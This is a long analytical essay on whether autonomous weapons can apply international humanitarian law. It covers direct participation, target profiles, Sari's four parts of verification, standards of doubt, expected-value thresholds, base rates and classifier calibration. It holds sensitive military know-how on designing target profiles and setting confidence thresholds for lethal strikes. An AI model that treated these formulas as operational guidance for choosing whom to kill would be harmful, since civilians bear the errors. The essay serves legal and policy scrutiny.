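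Wood denies that technical limits are an excuse, although this argument could seem to reward armed forces for buying weapons with poor sensors. Those limits determine where a commander may use the weapon. A weapon that was certain to kill everyone, including those it had already wounded, would break the ban on fighting so as to leave no survivors. In Wood's view, an autonomous weapon therefore needs at least some ability to recognise people who are out of the fight, unless its users limit it to single strikes that cannot hit the same people again. The ICRC similarly worries that swarms could return repeatedly to soldiers whom earlier strikes had disabled.

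A soldier can go from lawful target to protected person within seconds, by dropping a rifle or losing consciousness. This is a serious problem for the person who activates the weapon, because they cannot know what will happen later. It is less of an obstacle to writing the rule, because a programmer can require the weapon to check again just before it fires. That check still depends on how reliably the weapon can recognise what has changed.

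### Circumstances nobody thought of

Suchman argues that the problem is broader than the difficulty of any one test, because soldiers always have to interpret their orders. She considers vagueness in an order useful because it lets soldiers adapt to what they find in a place the officer who wrote the order may never have seen. A machine's designers, she argues, must state unambiguously the conditions under which it should act. But international humanitarian law (IHL) gives them no positive description of a civilian.

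She also draws on the computer scientist David Parnas, who criticised the American plan for a missile shield in the 1980s. Engineers can check that a program does what its specification requires. That check does not show whether the specification fits the conditions of a real war, and the enemy will try to make sure it does not. If a weapon attacks groups of men with rifles, fighters will learn to travel alone and hide their rifles.

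Legal philosophers say that general terms of this kind have an "open texture". H. L. A. Hart's example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but whether it covers bicycles or toy cars is unsettled until somebody decides. Similarly, "direct participation" clearly covers a civilian who fires at troops and not one who buys war bonds, but new kinds of conduct keep appearing in between.

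*Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (Saito, Godsoe and Phan, 2026) describes a hypothetical case that the ICRC could hardly have had in mind in 2009. Three civilian hackers use AI to attack an enemy's computers. The first asks a language model to help write the attack software, then launches it himself. The second approves each step that an AI agent proposes. Both cause the harm directly. The third gives a team of AI agents a goal and leaves them to pursue it, so the harm results from choices the software makes after he has gone.

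The last hacker's act is more than one causal step from the harm. It also doesn't qualify as an integral part of a coordinated operation, because on this reading that test requires other people whose acts the law can classify. The ICRC's criteria would therefore group the last hacker with weapons researchers and factory workers, who are not taking a direct part in hostilities.

One could object that the ICRC already treats laying a mine as direct participation, even though the mine may explode long after the minelayer has gone. Saito and colleagues reply that the minelayer has fixed in advance what the mine will do, while the hacker has left the important decisions to the software. Lawyers may accept this distinction, or they may stretch "one causal step" to cover the hacker. Either way, someone will have to make a decision that a program written in 2009 would not have contained.

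Of the critics' four claims, only this one supports the stronger conclusion that nobody can specify the judgment completely. The ICRC concedes something similar about acts of preparation, saying that whether they count depends on factors that "cannot be comprehensively described in abstract terms". But people do not have a complete rule either. The soldiers in Kunar who fired on girls cutting grass had also failed to think of an exception.

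IHL requires an attacker who is in doubt to treat a person as a civilian. An autonomous weapon could follow a similar default and hold its fire whenever a case fell outside its rule. Gaps in the rule would then let some fighters escape without endangering civilians, but only if the weapon recognized the exceptions, and an unforeseen exception often looks like an ordinary case. The girls in Kunar fitted the soldiers' idea of an enemy so well that the soldiers never felt the doubt that should have protected them.

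### Could a machine learn from examples instead?

A program can learn to recognise cats without anyone writing rules for it. Developers collect thousands of pictures and label those that contain cats, and the program finds the patterns that distinguish them from the rest. Defenders of autonomous weapons can argue that a program could learn to recognise fighters in the same way, so it would not matter that the judgment is hard to put into words.

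Suchman anticipated this reply and pointed out that learning programs still take in only the kinds of data their designers chose, while a soldier can use anything that turns out to matter. A program trained on video cannot use a remark by a local policeman. This objection is weaker than it was in 2016, because current AI models can process text, sound and images together and can describe scenes that nobody prepared them for. However, they can use the policeman's remark only if somebody supplies it.

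The labels are a harder problem. Almost anyone can correctly label a picture of a cat, but the correct label for a video of the weapons thief depends on where the crates went afterwards. A person who has only the video must guess, and the program will learn to imitate the guesses. Training a program on the Uruzgan footage with the drone crew's labels would have taught it that a convoy of frightened travellers was an enemy force. The correct labels became known only because the strike led to a large investigation.

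Even if investigators established all the facts, lawyers would not always agree on how the law applied to those facts. The ICRC reports that major disagreements persisted among the experts it consulted for its guidance. If a developer asked lawyers to label the driver on his way to the port, one who followed the ICRC would mark him as protected, and one who followed the Pentagon might not.

The experts also disagree about how to classify unclear cases. The American law professor Michael Schmitt, whom Krebsbach cites, has argued that these cases should count as direct participation, because this gives civilians a reason to stay away from the fighting. Nils Melzer, who oversaw the ICRC's guidance, replied that such a presumption would expose civilians to even more mistaken attacks.

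A developer could deal with disputed labels in several ways, each with a drawback. Taking a majority vote makes the weapon's behaviour depend on who was on the panel. If six lawyers out of ten call someone a target, the program is trained on the label "target", with no record that four disagreed. The developer could instead record that 60% of the lawyers said "target", but this number measures how far lawyers disagree about the law, not the chance that the person is a fighter. Leaving out the disputed cases would give the program no training on the hardest ones, yet it might still produce a confident answer when one came up.

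The remaining option is to have every label follow one state's doctrine. The labels would be more consistent, but the state would have to decide the disputed questions itself, which learning from examples was supposed to avoid. Its decisions would also be harder to inspect in thousands of labels than in a written rule.

General-purpose AI models reduce the need for labelled examples, because a developer can give a model the text of a legal test and instruct it to apply the test to a new case. The developer would still have to choose between the ICRC's test and the American one, and the model would still need information about where the truck was going.

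### Restating the law in observable terms

Vestner (2024), a researcher at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, agrees with critics that the law of targeting is vague and gives commanders wide discretion, while software needs exact instructions. The critics conclude that the software cannot comply with the law. In *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, Vestner instead predicts that states will make the law more precise by spelling out what they take it to mean in terms a machine can measure. He calls this "objectivisation".

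A state could define in advance which scenarios count as direct participation. Vestner thinks the threshold of harm and direct causation can be observed objectively. He accepts that the link to the conflict is difficult because it depends heavily on perceived intent, and he expects armed forces to infer it from behaviour. To decide whether someone counts as wounded, they could ask whether the person needs medical help and is committing no hostile act. They would either drop any question about the person's intent or replace it with one about movements. Surrender seems to fit this approach best, and Vestner cites trials in which a system identified people surrendering.

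If states published such definitions as lists of scenarios, outsiders could criticise them more easily than an officer's claim to have acted reasonably. Allies that shared their definitions might gradually reach a common standard and apply it to their soldiers as well. However, Vestner notes that states may prefer to keep the law vague because that leaves them more freedom.

Vestner mainly predicts what states will do, and they could do it without getting the law right. One way to check a rule is to try it on cases whose answer is already known. A rule to spare anyone who has dropped his weapon and raised his hands gives the right answer in most cases of surrender. A rule to attack anyone carrying weapons out of a base gives the wrong answer for a thief who only wants money. That second rule would not make the law more precise, because it would remove one of the three criteria. Vestner himself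 compares the use of predefined scenarios to signature strikes. He also seems too optimistic about causation, since a moving truck may give no sign of whether its ammunition is going to the front or to the port.

The ICRC maintains that nobody can reduce these assessments to formulas or numbers that a programmer could put into a target profile, but Vestner expects states to do so. Both could be right if states adopt numbers that leave out part of the law.

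A rule for a weapon does not have to capture the whole law, however. A state may forbid its weapons to attack people whom its soldiers could lawfully shoot, just as commanders already issue rules of engagement stricter than IHL. The rule would then only need to avoid permitting anything the law forbids. That is much easier but still not trivial, because even "attack only people who are firing at our troops" would permit an unlawful attack on the villager defending his home.

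### Keeping the weapon away from hard cases

A commander can also limit the weapon to situations where the difficult questions are unlikely to come up. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* bases its defence mainly on this point. It argues that the law of distinction mostly regulates how people use weapons, so a weapon that would be unlawful in a village may be lawful in a tank battle. In wars between states, much of the fighting is aimed at equipment, and soldiers usually wear uniforms. A weapon that targets tanks does not have to determine whether anybody is taking a direct part in hostilities.

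The ICRC partly agrees about equipment. It thinks a weapon that reacts to the sound, shape and course of a particular type of enemy submarine is unlikely to attack a merchant ship by mistake. It worries much more about a weapon designed to hit utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over, because fleeing civilians may be driving similar trucks.

Uniforms help less than vehicles do in identifying legitimate targets. They separate most soldiers from civilians, but army medics and chaplains wear them too, and so do soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Even if software could recognise every enemy uniform, it would still have to tell which of the people wearing them must not be attacked.

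It is not always simple to tell who is a legitimate target in wars between states either. Wood acknowledges that civilians joined the fighting on a large scale in parts of the Second World War. He also notes that Russia and Ukraine, both short of equipment, have used civilian vehicles to carry supplies, evacuate the wounded and bring assault troops to the front.

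## What does an autonomous weapon use in place of the judgment?

An autonomous weapon uses its target profile in place of a soldier's judgment. In a 2019 paper for the British campaign group Article 36, Richard Moyes contrasts this with how armies aim most other weapons. An artillery crew fires at a particular place and time because somebody has judged that the target is there. Nobody has to describe the target formally, so it can be anything with a location. The user of an autonomous weapon specifies what it may strike, and its sensors determine where and when it strikes.

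### From a legal category to a target profile

Before the weapon begins its search, people have to make four choices:

1. They choose a category of target, such as the enemy's air-defence radars, and check that the law allows attacks on its members.
2. They choose features that stand for the category and that a sensor can measure.
3. They set how closely a reading must match those features, which means trading missed targets against mistaken strikes.
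4. They limit the area and the time in which the weapon may search.

After that, the weapon compares what it senses with the profile and strikes when the match is close enough.

Legal meaning is easily lost at the second step, where a measurable feature, or proxy, replaces the legally relevant fact. Anti-personnel mines are the crudest example. An army lays them to hit enemy soldiers, but in Article 36's illustration the target profile is any weight over 10 kg, which also fits a child or a goat. An anti-vehicle mine might require more than 150 kg. Far fewer things weigh that much, but a farmer's loaded cart does.

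Article 36 also describes a weapon that reacts to the heat of vehicle engines. If the only vehicles in the area are enemy tanks, that profile is enough. On a road that civilians also use, the chance that a strike hits a military vehicle depends largely on how many civilian vehicles are there. The ICRC would consider an attack indiscriminate if the user activated a weapon against troop carriers where the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to set it off. The limits on area and time therefore have to make up for what the profile leaves out.

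Developers can also narrow the profile, for instance to the sound of one particular warship. A narrow profile has fewer uses, though, and the weapon may miss real targets whose readings differ slightly. Whether the profile is narrow or broad, a commander needs to know everything that matches it, including things nobody meant to hit. Article 36 warns against testing an engine-heat profile only on armoured vehicles and then telling commanders that the weapon attacks only armoured vehicles.

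With machine learning, people may be unable to identify the features that the software has learned to rely on. An object that wrongly matches the target profile may look nothing like a target to a human. If the software kept learning after activation, the weapon would apply a different profile from the one the user had judged. Article 36 suggests banning profiles that change during use, and the ICRC thinks weapons with such profiles would probably be indiscriminate by nature.

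Some participants in the UN talks have suggested adding profiles of things to spare, so that a weapon would hold its fire if it detected an ambulance. Article 36 warns that such a list would protect only what is on it, whereas the legal presumption of civilian status is general, and that many ambulances carry no visible emblem. It also warns that commanders might trust the weapon to avoid civilians and so approve attacks they would otherwise have refused. This second danger comes from relying on the list, since adding it can only prevent strikes if the commander would be justified in attacking without it.

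### The four parts of target verification

Armed forces usually have many people share the verification that Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes how NATO does this for planned attacks. Staff look for possible targets and collect intelligence about each one in a folder. Others check the quality of that intelligence, and reviewers then decide whether the target is a lawful military objective, a step called validation. All of this work concerns a description in a folder and may happen weeks before the attack.

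Just before striking, the crew must obtain positive identification. NATO defines this as reasonable certainty, based on observing and analysing a target's characteristics, that it is a valid military objective. The crew may use their eyes, electronic sensors or equipment that recognises friendly forces. When a target appears unexpectedly, a single team may do all the steps in quick succession, tracking the target continuously to avoid confusing it with something else.

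Positive identification does not always settle whether an attack is lawful. The researcher Merel Ekelhof, whom Sari cites, notes that a crew can sometimes formally obtain positive identification from one intelligence source that does not show the target's legal status. For example, a crew may be certain that it has found the house described in the target folder, even though the folder is wrong about who lives there.

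Sari divides the duty of target verification into four parts:

- Information gathering: collecting evidence about the possible target and its surroundings.
- Reliability assessment: judging how far to trust that evidence, which may be out of date or planted by the enemy.
- Legal characterisation: deciding whether, on those facts, the law allows an attack.
- Individuation: confirming that the person or object about to be struck is the one that the other three parts concerned.

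Article 57 expressly mentions only the legal characterisation. Sari derives the other parts from what it means to verify something and from earlier drafts of the rule, one of which required attackers to make sure their objectives were "duly identified".

### A radar and a gun

The Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), is a loitering munition for destroying air-defence radars. Its user programs it to fly to an area, where it circles and listens for radar signals. It compares each signal with a library of known enemy radars and dives onto one that matches. Unlike a pilot who fires a missile at a radar already located, the Harpy's user does not need to know beforehand where any radar is, or even whether there is one.

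Palladyne AI, an American company that markets the Harpy with IAI, advertises it as "fully autonomous". In Sari's analysis, however, people do much of the verification. They decide that hostile air-defence radars are military objectives, assemble the library of radar signals, and set how closely a detected signal must match it. The weapon then compares the signals it detects with the library.

For comparison, Sari describes the SPICE-250, a guided bomb made by the Israeli company Rafael. According to Rafael, the bomb is trained before the strike, using deep learning, to recognise a type of target through a camera. Because the pilot normally assigns each bomb its target, Sari imagines a more independent weapon with the same technology. Its user sends it to find mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns whose positions are unknown. The weapon classifies what its camera detects, ranks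 the matches if there are several, and tracks the chosen one until it strikes.

| Part of verification | Harpy | Weapon modelled on the SPICE-250 |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | People supply the signal library; the weapon detects signals in the area | People supply the target types; the weapon's camera scans the area |
| Reliability assessment | People set the required match; the weapon tests each signal against it | People set the required match; the weapon tests each object against learned features |
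| Legal characterisation | People, before launch, for one class | People, before launch, for several classes |
| Individuation | The weapon, from the signal itself | The weapon, from learned proxies, while tracking the object |

The two weapons differ mainly in how closely their evidence is connected to the legal category. The Harpy reacts to the emission that makes something an active air-defence radar, while the other weapon reacts to shapes and textures that usually go with a gun. A wreck or an exhibit outside a museum may have the same shape, although destroying it would offer no military advantage. How often such software makes mistakes has to be measured, but the Harpy's method avoids this source of error.

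Even the radar signal that the Harpy homes in on does not answer every legal question, because a neutral neighbouring country may operate the same model of radar. Agnieszka Jachec-Neale, a lawyer whom Sari cites, notes that commanders cannot rely on abstract categories alone, because each object must meet the legal test in the circumstances at the time. Sari's statement that people complete the legal characterisation before launch is therefore true of the class of radar, but it is true of an individual radar only if nothing unusual applies to it.

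Sari adds that the division of work would be less clear if the SPICE-like weapon adjusted its own profile or match threshold, because it would then be partly redoing the legal characterisation. According to Rafael, the learning happens before the strike, so people could in principle still inspect the result.

Manufacturers are already combining the two methods. *MINI HARPY* (2025), an IAI sales brochure, advertises a successor with a camera as well as a radar seeker, which IAI says can automatically find and attack targets that emit no signal. The weapon presumably identifies those targets by how they look. IAI also offers a fully autonomous mode and one with a person in the loop, so an army could move tasks between people and machine without buying a different weapon.

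### A person as the target

Suppose that a developer now wants a profile for enemy fighters.

A weapon's camera could record a man's clothes, his posture and whether he is carrying something long and thin, but not his role in an armed group or the purpose of what he is doing. An intelligence officer might know these things about a particular man, and a weapon might then be able to recognise him, but in that case people have already selected the target.

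As a measure of reliability, the weapon could use how closely the man resembles the armed men in its training examples. A very close match would mean he is probably armed, but not that armed men in this valley are fighters. Sari also thinks judging the credibility of a piece of intelligence is hard to automate because it depends on qualitative assessments.

People can characterise a whole class of radars before launch, but they can do this for few classes of people. "Members of the enemy's armed forces" comes closest, although it includes medics and the wounded. "People digging beside roads" is unworkable. In a 2021 report for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac write that some states would accept height, age, gait or assigned gender as evidence of whether someone is a combatant. Some would also presume that anyone in a defined area of heavy fighting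 is a target. International humanitarian law (IHL) does not expressly forbid such indicators, but the researchers doubt that they are enough on their own. Sari notes that under the American *Law of War Manual*, being a male of military age is not a sufficient basis for attack.

Individuation is harder than it may look, because software can follow a person's body, but his legal status can change while his body looks much the same. A weapon could kill a man who has lost consciousness behind a wall with his rifle beside him, because he may still match the profile after he has become legally protected. The Harpy makes the opposite error. It breaks off its attack if the radar stops transmitting, even though a silent radar is usually still a lawful target.

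Some of the relevant facts have partial proxies. Uniforms indicate membership of an army, and a weapon could look for the recognised signals of surrender. But a continuing combat role, the purpose of an act and many kinds of incapacity have no good proxy. Article 36 concludes that a weapon aimed at people in general might be lawful only where its users had effectively kept civilians out. Even there, it would endanger soldiers who were already out of the fight.

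### When is verification complete?

The ICRC holds that only humans may determine whether an attack is lawful. By definition, nobody intervenes after a user activates an autonomous weapon, so the ICRC wants the user to judge every possible strike beforehand. It therefore treats each strike as an attack that began at activation. It compares this with the UN protocol on mines, which applies several rules on attacks from the moment someone lays a mine.

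Sari thinks this misreads the duty. Article 57 refers to verifying "the objectives to be attacked", and courts have applied the law of distinction to particular targets. In the case of Dragomir Milošević, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo, judges required a case-by-case assessment and refused to treat attacks as lawful based on the character of the zones they hit. When someone launches a Harpy, there is not yet a particular radar to assess. Sari concludes that nobody can complete the verification at launch, so the weapon has to do the rest.

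According to Sari, anyone who says machines may never make legal assessments must therefore either drop that claim or accept that no autonomous weapon could ever be lawful, as the lawyers Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti argue. The ICRC has done neither. It allows machines to do "technical tasks", but Sari doubts that anyone can separate these from legal ones, since comparing a signal with a library is itself part of verification.

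The ICRC's position is more coherent than this suggests, because an assessment of every possible target also covers the individual target. If a navy knows that only enemy warships will enter a stretch of water, it knows that whichever ship sets off its weapon will be an enemy warship. This works only if the assessment leaves no possible target out, which is why the ICRC wants strict limits on the types of target and on the area and duration of use.

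The two positions lead to different results where lawful targets and civilian objects are mixed together. The user cannot approve every possible strike there in advance, because some of what the weapon will encounter is civilian. The ICRC would not allow the weapon to be used in these conditions. Sari would, if the weapon can verify targets to the standard the law demands of people. Sari's position makes the lawfulness of the attack depend on how well the weapon recognises what it encounters, which the ICRC's approach tries to avoid.

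According to Sari, the duty to do everything feasible requires armies to involve people in verification if people can feasibly do it with greater confidence than the machine, other things being equal. But Sari counts speed as a military consideration, so an army could leave people out if waiting for them would mean losing nearly all the military advantage. The ICRC answers that choosing an autonomous weapon does not excuse an army from taking a precaution that another weapon would have allowed.

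States have not settled when an attack with an autonomous weapon begins. Boulanin and colleagues write that it could begin when the user activates the weapon, when the weapon identifies someone as a possible target, or when it selects that person. They also ask how long an assessment made in advance stays valid. The prevailing view among states is that this depends on the surroundings. An assessment may stay valid for hours on an empty stretch of sea but for less than a minute on a busy street.

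### Weighing civilian harm when nobody knows the target

The same dispute affects proportionality, because the expected civilian harm depends on where the target is. An enemy radar on a bare hill and another beside a block of flats may send out the same signal, which carries no information about who lives nearby, so both match the Harpy's profile equally well.

Under the ICRC's approach, the user must be satisfied before activating the weapon that every possible strike would be proportionate, including one on the radar beside the flats. The military advantage may also be uncertain, because destroying a radar matters more on some days than on others. If the strikes are part of one larger attack on the enemy's air defences, the ICRC lets the user count that wider advantage. Otherwise, the user must justify each possible strike separately.

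Sari argues that the proportionality rule applies only once there is a specific target, which with these weapons means after activation. The people who launched the weapon are still bound by the rule, and Sari sees three ways for them to comply:

- The weapon sends what it has found to a person, who makes the assessment. This is possible but slow, and it requires a communications link.
- The weapon makes the assessment itself. Sari reports near-universal agreement that AI cannot yet make the contextual and value-based judgments this requires.
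- The weapon breaks off whenever it detects a risk to civilians or their property, so that no weighing is necessary. This asks less of the technology but makes the weapon much less useful.

The last option is the most plausible for a weapon out of contact with its user, but it would work only if the weapon could recognise what it was supposed to spare. Almost every target in a town has somebody's property nearby, so a weapon that followed the instruction strictly would hardly ever fire.

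If attacks on different military objectives would bring a similar advantage, Article 57 requires the attacker to choose the one likely to endanger civilians least. The SPICE-like weapon ranks its targets itself. Its user can set the criteria in advance but cannot compare the targets, because they are unknown until the weapon finds them.

### When a person approves each target

Decision-support systems avoid these timing problems because a person still decides about each target. The American Project Maven software detects and classifies objects in video and satellite images for analysts. Israel's Habsora system reportedly suggests targets after comparing telephone, image and location data, for example to check that a suspect phone is at a certain address. The person who receives the suggestion can question the intelligence, ask who else is in the building and call for another look.

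However, that person may do none of this. Sari notes that some of these systems may reduce the operator's decision to a confirmation. The system's legal classification can depend on that confirmation. Under the UN expert group's text of June 2026, a weapon is not a lethal autonomous weapon if the people planning or carrying out the attack determine the specific target or group of targets. Some delegations fear that an army could escape the definition by having someone approve whatever the machine proposes. An officer who has ten seconds and sees only an address and a match score has little more information about the people inside than an autonomous weapon would have.

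## How sure must an attacker be, and can a confidence score show it?

An attacker who is in doubt about whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one, but Additional Protocol I does not define how much doubt is enough. Belgium and Britain proposed a limit during the negotiations, according to *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* by Schmitt and Schauss (2019), then both at the US Naval War College. Under the proposal, an attacker would no longer have had to presume that someone was a civilian once there were "reasonable grounds for supposing" that the person was about to commit a hostile act. The other delegates rejected this and left the question open.

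Soldiers can apply words such as "reasonable", but an autonomous weapon that strikes when a match score passes a set level needs a number, which its user has to choose before launch.

### The standards in use

Sari sets out how the main authorities describe the certainty an attacker needs.

| Authority | Standard |
|---|---|
| The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the treaty | Call for more information even if there is only "slight doubt" |
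| United Kingdom | Give the benefit of the doubt only where doubt is "substantial" |
| Norway | Attack only if the target is "more likely than not" lawful |
| France and Spain | "Reasonable certainty" |
| United States | An honest, good-faith belief that does not rest on "mere speculation" |

Many lawyers consider the "slight doubt" standard unrealistic. Intelligence in war is rarely complete, and some doubt nearly always remains when insurgents hide among civilians. But the commentary requires an attacker with a slight doubt to ask for more information; it does not forbid the attack. The British manual applies its standard after the attacker has assessed the available information. An army could follow both by sending a drone back for another look when there is a slight doubt and holding fire if a substantial doubt remains.

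The British manual adds that the rule on doubt does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops. The same doubt might therefore rule out a strike planned from a safe distance but not a shot by soldiers who think they are about to come under fire.

Only Norway's standard translates directly into a number, since "more likely than not" means a probability above 50%. That threshold is a minimum, because the attacker must also do everything feasible to verify the target. "Reasonable certainty" presumably means more than 50%, but there is no agreed figure for how much more.

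In July 2023, the U.S. Department of Defense revised its *Law of War Manual* to require commanders to presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. The manual had previously denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status. Under the revision, commanders may attack despite "some doubt" if they act in good faith and take feasible precautions. In announcing the change, the department stressed that commanders could still act "at the speed of relevance".

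Geoffrey Corn, a law professor and former army intelligence officer, thinks the manual's new text leaves out the most important part, a requirement that the attacker's belief be reasonable. In *What's In a Presumption?*, published on West Point's law-of-war blog, Articles of War, he imagines a commander who honestly believes he is attacking a military objective when no reasonable commander would have thought so. A test of good faith alone would seem to excuse him. Michael Schmitt reads the manual more favourably in *Handling Uncertainty in the Law of Attack* (Articles of War, 2023), because it also refers to what is reasonable in the circumstances.

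A test of honest belief is hard to apply to an autonomous weapon. Software has no honest beliefs, and the person who launched the weapon has none about the particular man it strikes. At most, the user can honestly believe that nearly everyone the weapon strikes in this area will be a lawful target, and whether that belief is reasonable depends largely on numbers.

### Should the threshold depend on the stakes?

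Schmitt and Schauss reject a single level of certainty for all attacks. In their view, the more valuable the target, the more uncertainty an attacker may accept. If killing a commander would disrupt the enemy's operations during a battle, an attack might be lawful despite a significant chance that the target is someone else. The same chance of error might make an attack on a low-ranking fighter unlawful. Sari also calls the search for a fixed threshold "misconceived". Even the ICRC's guidance on direct participation, which Schmitt and Schauss quote, accepts that the standard of doubt depends partly on the urgency of the situation and the harm an error would cause.

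Other scholars would vary the threshold differently. Corn borrows standards from the American law on searches and arrests. "Reasonable suspicion" would be enough to attack what appear to be enemy soldiers in a conventional battle, but an attack on a house would require "probable cause". Attacking a civilian would require still stronger evidence that the person was taking a direct part in hostilities.

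Adil Haque, another American law professor, argues that for any attack, the evidence that someone is a lawful target must at least clearly outweigh the evidence that he is not. Above that minimum, the required certainty rises quickly as the danger from holding fire falls. A soldier who sees three armed men threatening nobody would have to be "reasonably convinced" that they were insurgents. If they seemed about to kill far more than three people, a "reasonable belief" would be enough. Haque reasons that mistakenly killing an innocent person is worse than mistakenly sparing someone who may go on to kill. Schmitt and Schauss object that this brings moral philosophy into the law.

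### The simplest formula

Suppose that a strike on a lawful target is worth A, a strike on a protected person costs C, and holding fire counts as zero. If p is the probability that the target is lawful, the expected gain from striking is pA and the expected loss is (1 − p)C. Striking makes sense only if

pA > (1 − p)C, or, rearranged, p > C/(A + C).

If C is nine times A, the attacker needs a probability above 0.9 that the target is lawful. If C is 99 times A, the probability must be above 0.99. If C and A are equal, it must only be above 0.5, so an army that attacked whenever a target was more likely than not to be lawful would be treating the killing of a civilian as no worse than the escape of a fighter.

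Schmitt and Schauss use a longer formula that also includes the probability that the attack will kill the target and the strength of the link between that death and the military effect the attacker wants. For an attack on a person, the probability of death is usually the same whoever the person turns out to be, so it cancels out, but the link to the military effect still affects the threshold. If a deputy is ready to replace an insurgent leader, so that killing the leader would bring only half the expected benefit, A is halved and the threshold in the first example rises from 0.9 to about 0.95.

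The formula can also set an alarmingly low threshold. If the benefit of a correct strike were four times the harm of a wrongful one, the threshold would fall to 0.2, and the attacker could shoot someone who was probably a civilian. Schmitt and Schauss rule out attacks based on speculation, but that would not exclude an attack based on a 20% chance supported by good evidence. Norway's standard would forbid the attack however valuable the target.

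One defense of weighing a target's value against the risk of error is that proportionality already weighs military advantage against civilian harm. The comparison is legally weak because proportionality never permits directing an attack at civilians.

However, any rule that requires less than complete certainty allows some wrongful strikes, so it implies a ratio of C to A even if nobody writes one down.

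Many lawyers reject such formulas, and Schmitt and Schauss themselves warn against applying theirs mechanically. Nobody can put a figure on the value of disrupting an enemy's communications, let alone measure it in the same units as a child's death. A commander who wanted to attack could choose figures that allowed it. The probability used is often only an impression. The US manual therefore rejects any "fixed standard of evidence or proof", and the test in an expert manual on air and missile warfare is whether the doubt would make a reasonable attacker abstain.

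Refusing to give a number also causes problems. Brian Cox, a former US military lawyer, complains in Articles of War's *Practical Concerns Related to the Presumption of Civilian Status* that legal advisers must now tell commanders to presume civilian status in case of doubt, but cannot say how much certainty overcomes the presumption. The user of an autonomous weapon must still choose a figure. They could set a lower threshold for missile launchers than for lorries, but could not adjust it for a particular launcher that the weapon has yet to find. A target's value can also change from day to day, so the threshold may be out of date when the weapon fires.

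### When fighters are rare

The probability that a flagged person is a fighter depends on the base rate, the share of fighters among everyone the weapon observes. Suppose it observes 1,000 people, 20 of them fighters, and its classifier flags 95% of fighters and 2% of civilians. It will flag 19 fighters and about 20 of the 980 civilians, so about half of the people it flags are civilians.

| Fighters among 1,000 people | False-positive rate | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Fighters as a share of those flagged |
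|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 19 | About 20 | 49% |
| 500 | 2% | 475 | 10 | 98% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 19 | About 1 | 95% |

The same software that fails a 0.9 threshold in the valley with 20 fighters passes it easily where half the people are fighters. To pass in the valley, it would need a false-positive rate of about 0.2% or less, and confirming a rate that low takes thousands of test cases. The commander also has to know the base rate, but usually has only a rough guess. If the valley had only 5 fighters, even the classifier with a 0.1% false-positive rate would fail, because only about 83% of the people it flagged would be fighters.

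Charles Trumbull, a former State Department lawyer, imagines a weapon with a similar problem in Articles of War's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025). It recognises 99% of enemy armoured vehicles but mistakes one in ten school buses for an armoured vehicle. If it encountered ten buses for every armoured vehicle, about half of its strikes would hit buses. To reduce that share to 10%, it would have to encounter at least ten armoured vehicles for every eleven buses.

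Trumbull suggests using the weapon at night and keeping it at least 500 feet from schools, where buses are usually parked. Keeping away from schools raises the base rate, because the weapon encounters fewer buses. Using it at night mainly makes a mistake less harmful, since children are unlikely to be on board. But an empty school bus is still a civilian object, which nobody may attack.

A second source of evidence can help a great deal if its errors are independent of the first source's. If an equally accurate classifier with independent errors checked the 39 or so people flagged in the valley, it would flag about 18 of the fighters again and, on average, fewer than one of the civilians. Another look through the same camera would help much less, because a farmer whose hoe resembles a rifle will probably still look armed a second later. According to Sari, Denmark's military manual requires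 several types of information about a target, preferably independent ones.

### What a score of 0.95 means

Many classifiers give each detection a score between 0 and 1. A classifier is well calibrated if these scores match how often it is right, so that 95% of the people who score 0.95 are fighters. Developers can check this by grouping test cases with similar scores and counting the fighters in each group. If only 80% of the people who score 0.95 are fighters, the classifier is overconfident, a problem researchers have found in many classifiers. Developers can correct this by converting that score to 0.8.

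A well-calibrated classifier may still be unable to tell fighters from other people. Because 2% of the people in the valley are fighters, software that gave everyone there a score of 0.02 would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would be useless for identifying the fighters.

Calibration can also fail when conditions change, which engineers call distribution shift. Suppose that developers test a classifier on equal numbers of fighters and civilians, and 95% of those who score 0.95 are fighters. A fighter is then 19 times as likely as a civilian to get that score. But in the valley there are 49 civilians for every fighter, so for every 19 fighters who score 0.95, 49 civilians will too. The chance that a person with that score is a fighter is therefore 19 in 68, or about 28%.

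In that example the classifier recognises people just as well as before, and a user who knew the new base rate could correct the score. There is no such simple correction when people or objects look different from those in the tests. Local farmers may carry unfamiliar tools, dust may blur the picture, or fighters may start dressing as shepherds. A classifier can give a high score to an object unlike any it has encountered, because it has to fit the object into the categories it has learned. Trumbull writes that a weapon trained on synthetic data may perform "slightly differently" in new surroundings, but the difference may be larger.

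Even a calibrated score is an average over many people. Suppose 100 people score 0.95 and, as calibration implies, 5 of them are civilians. If all 5 are among the 10 armed goatherds in the group, an armed goatherd in that group has only a 50% chance of being a fighter. An observer who can see that an armed person is herding goats should not rely on the 0.95.

The score also applies only to the category the developers labelled, such as "fighter". The probability that someone is a fighter is higher than the probability that he is a lawful target, because some fighters are wounded or surrendering.

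### Can a threshold replace the presumption?

A weapon with a threshold holds fire unless the evidence is strong enough, which is part of what a presumption of civilian status requires. Corn would say the presumption means little until somebody specifies what overcomes it. He compares it to the presumption of innocence, which would mean almost nothing to jurors who did not know what the prosecution must prove.

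Robert Lawless, who teaches law at West Point, argues in *The Civilian Presumption's Durability* (Articles of War) that the proof an attacker needs can vary. A squad leader in intense fighting may need relatively little, while officers with time to deliberate over a drone strike need much more. Lawless admits that in some battles the presumption that a person is a civilian could become so weak that it would hardly be a presumption. Lowering the confidence threshold for an attack to 0.2 would weaken it that much.

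A threshold also doesn't reflect where the probability comes from. A probability of 0.95 could come from an hour of observation or from a guess about the district. If 95% of the people in an area were fighters, everyone there would pass a threshold of 0.9 before the weapon had examined anybody. The US manual requires commanders to presume that a person is a civilian if no information indicates otherwise. Being in a front-line trench is some information about a person, but being in a district where most people are fighters is much weaker evidence. Haque's test addresses this problem by requiring evidence reliable enough to justify forming a belief at all.

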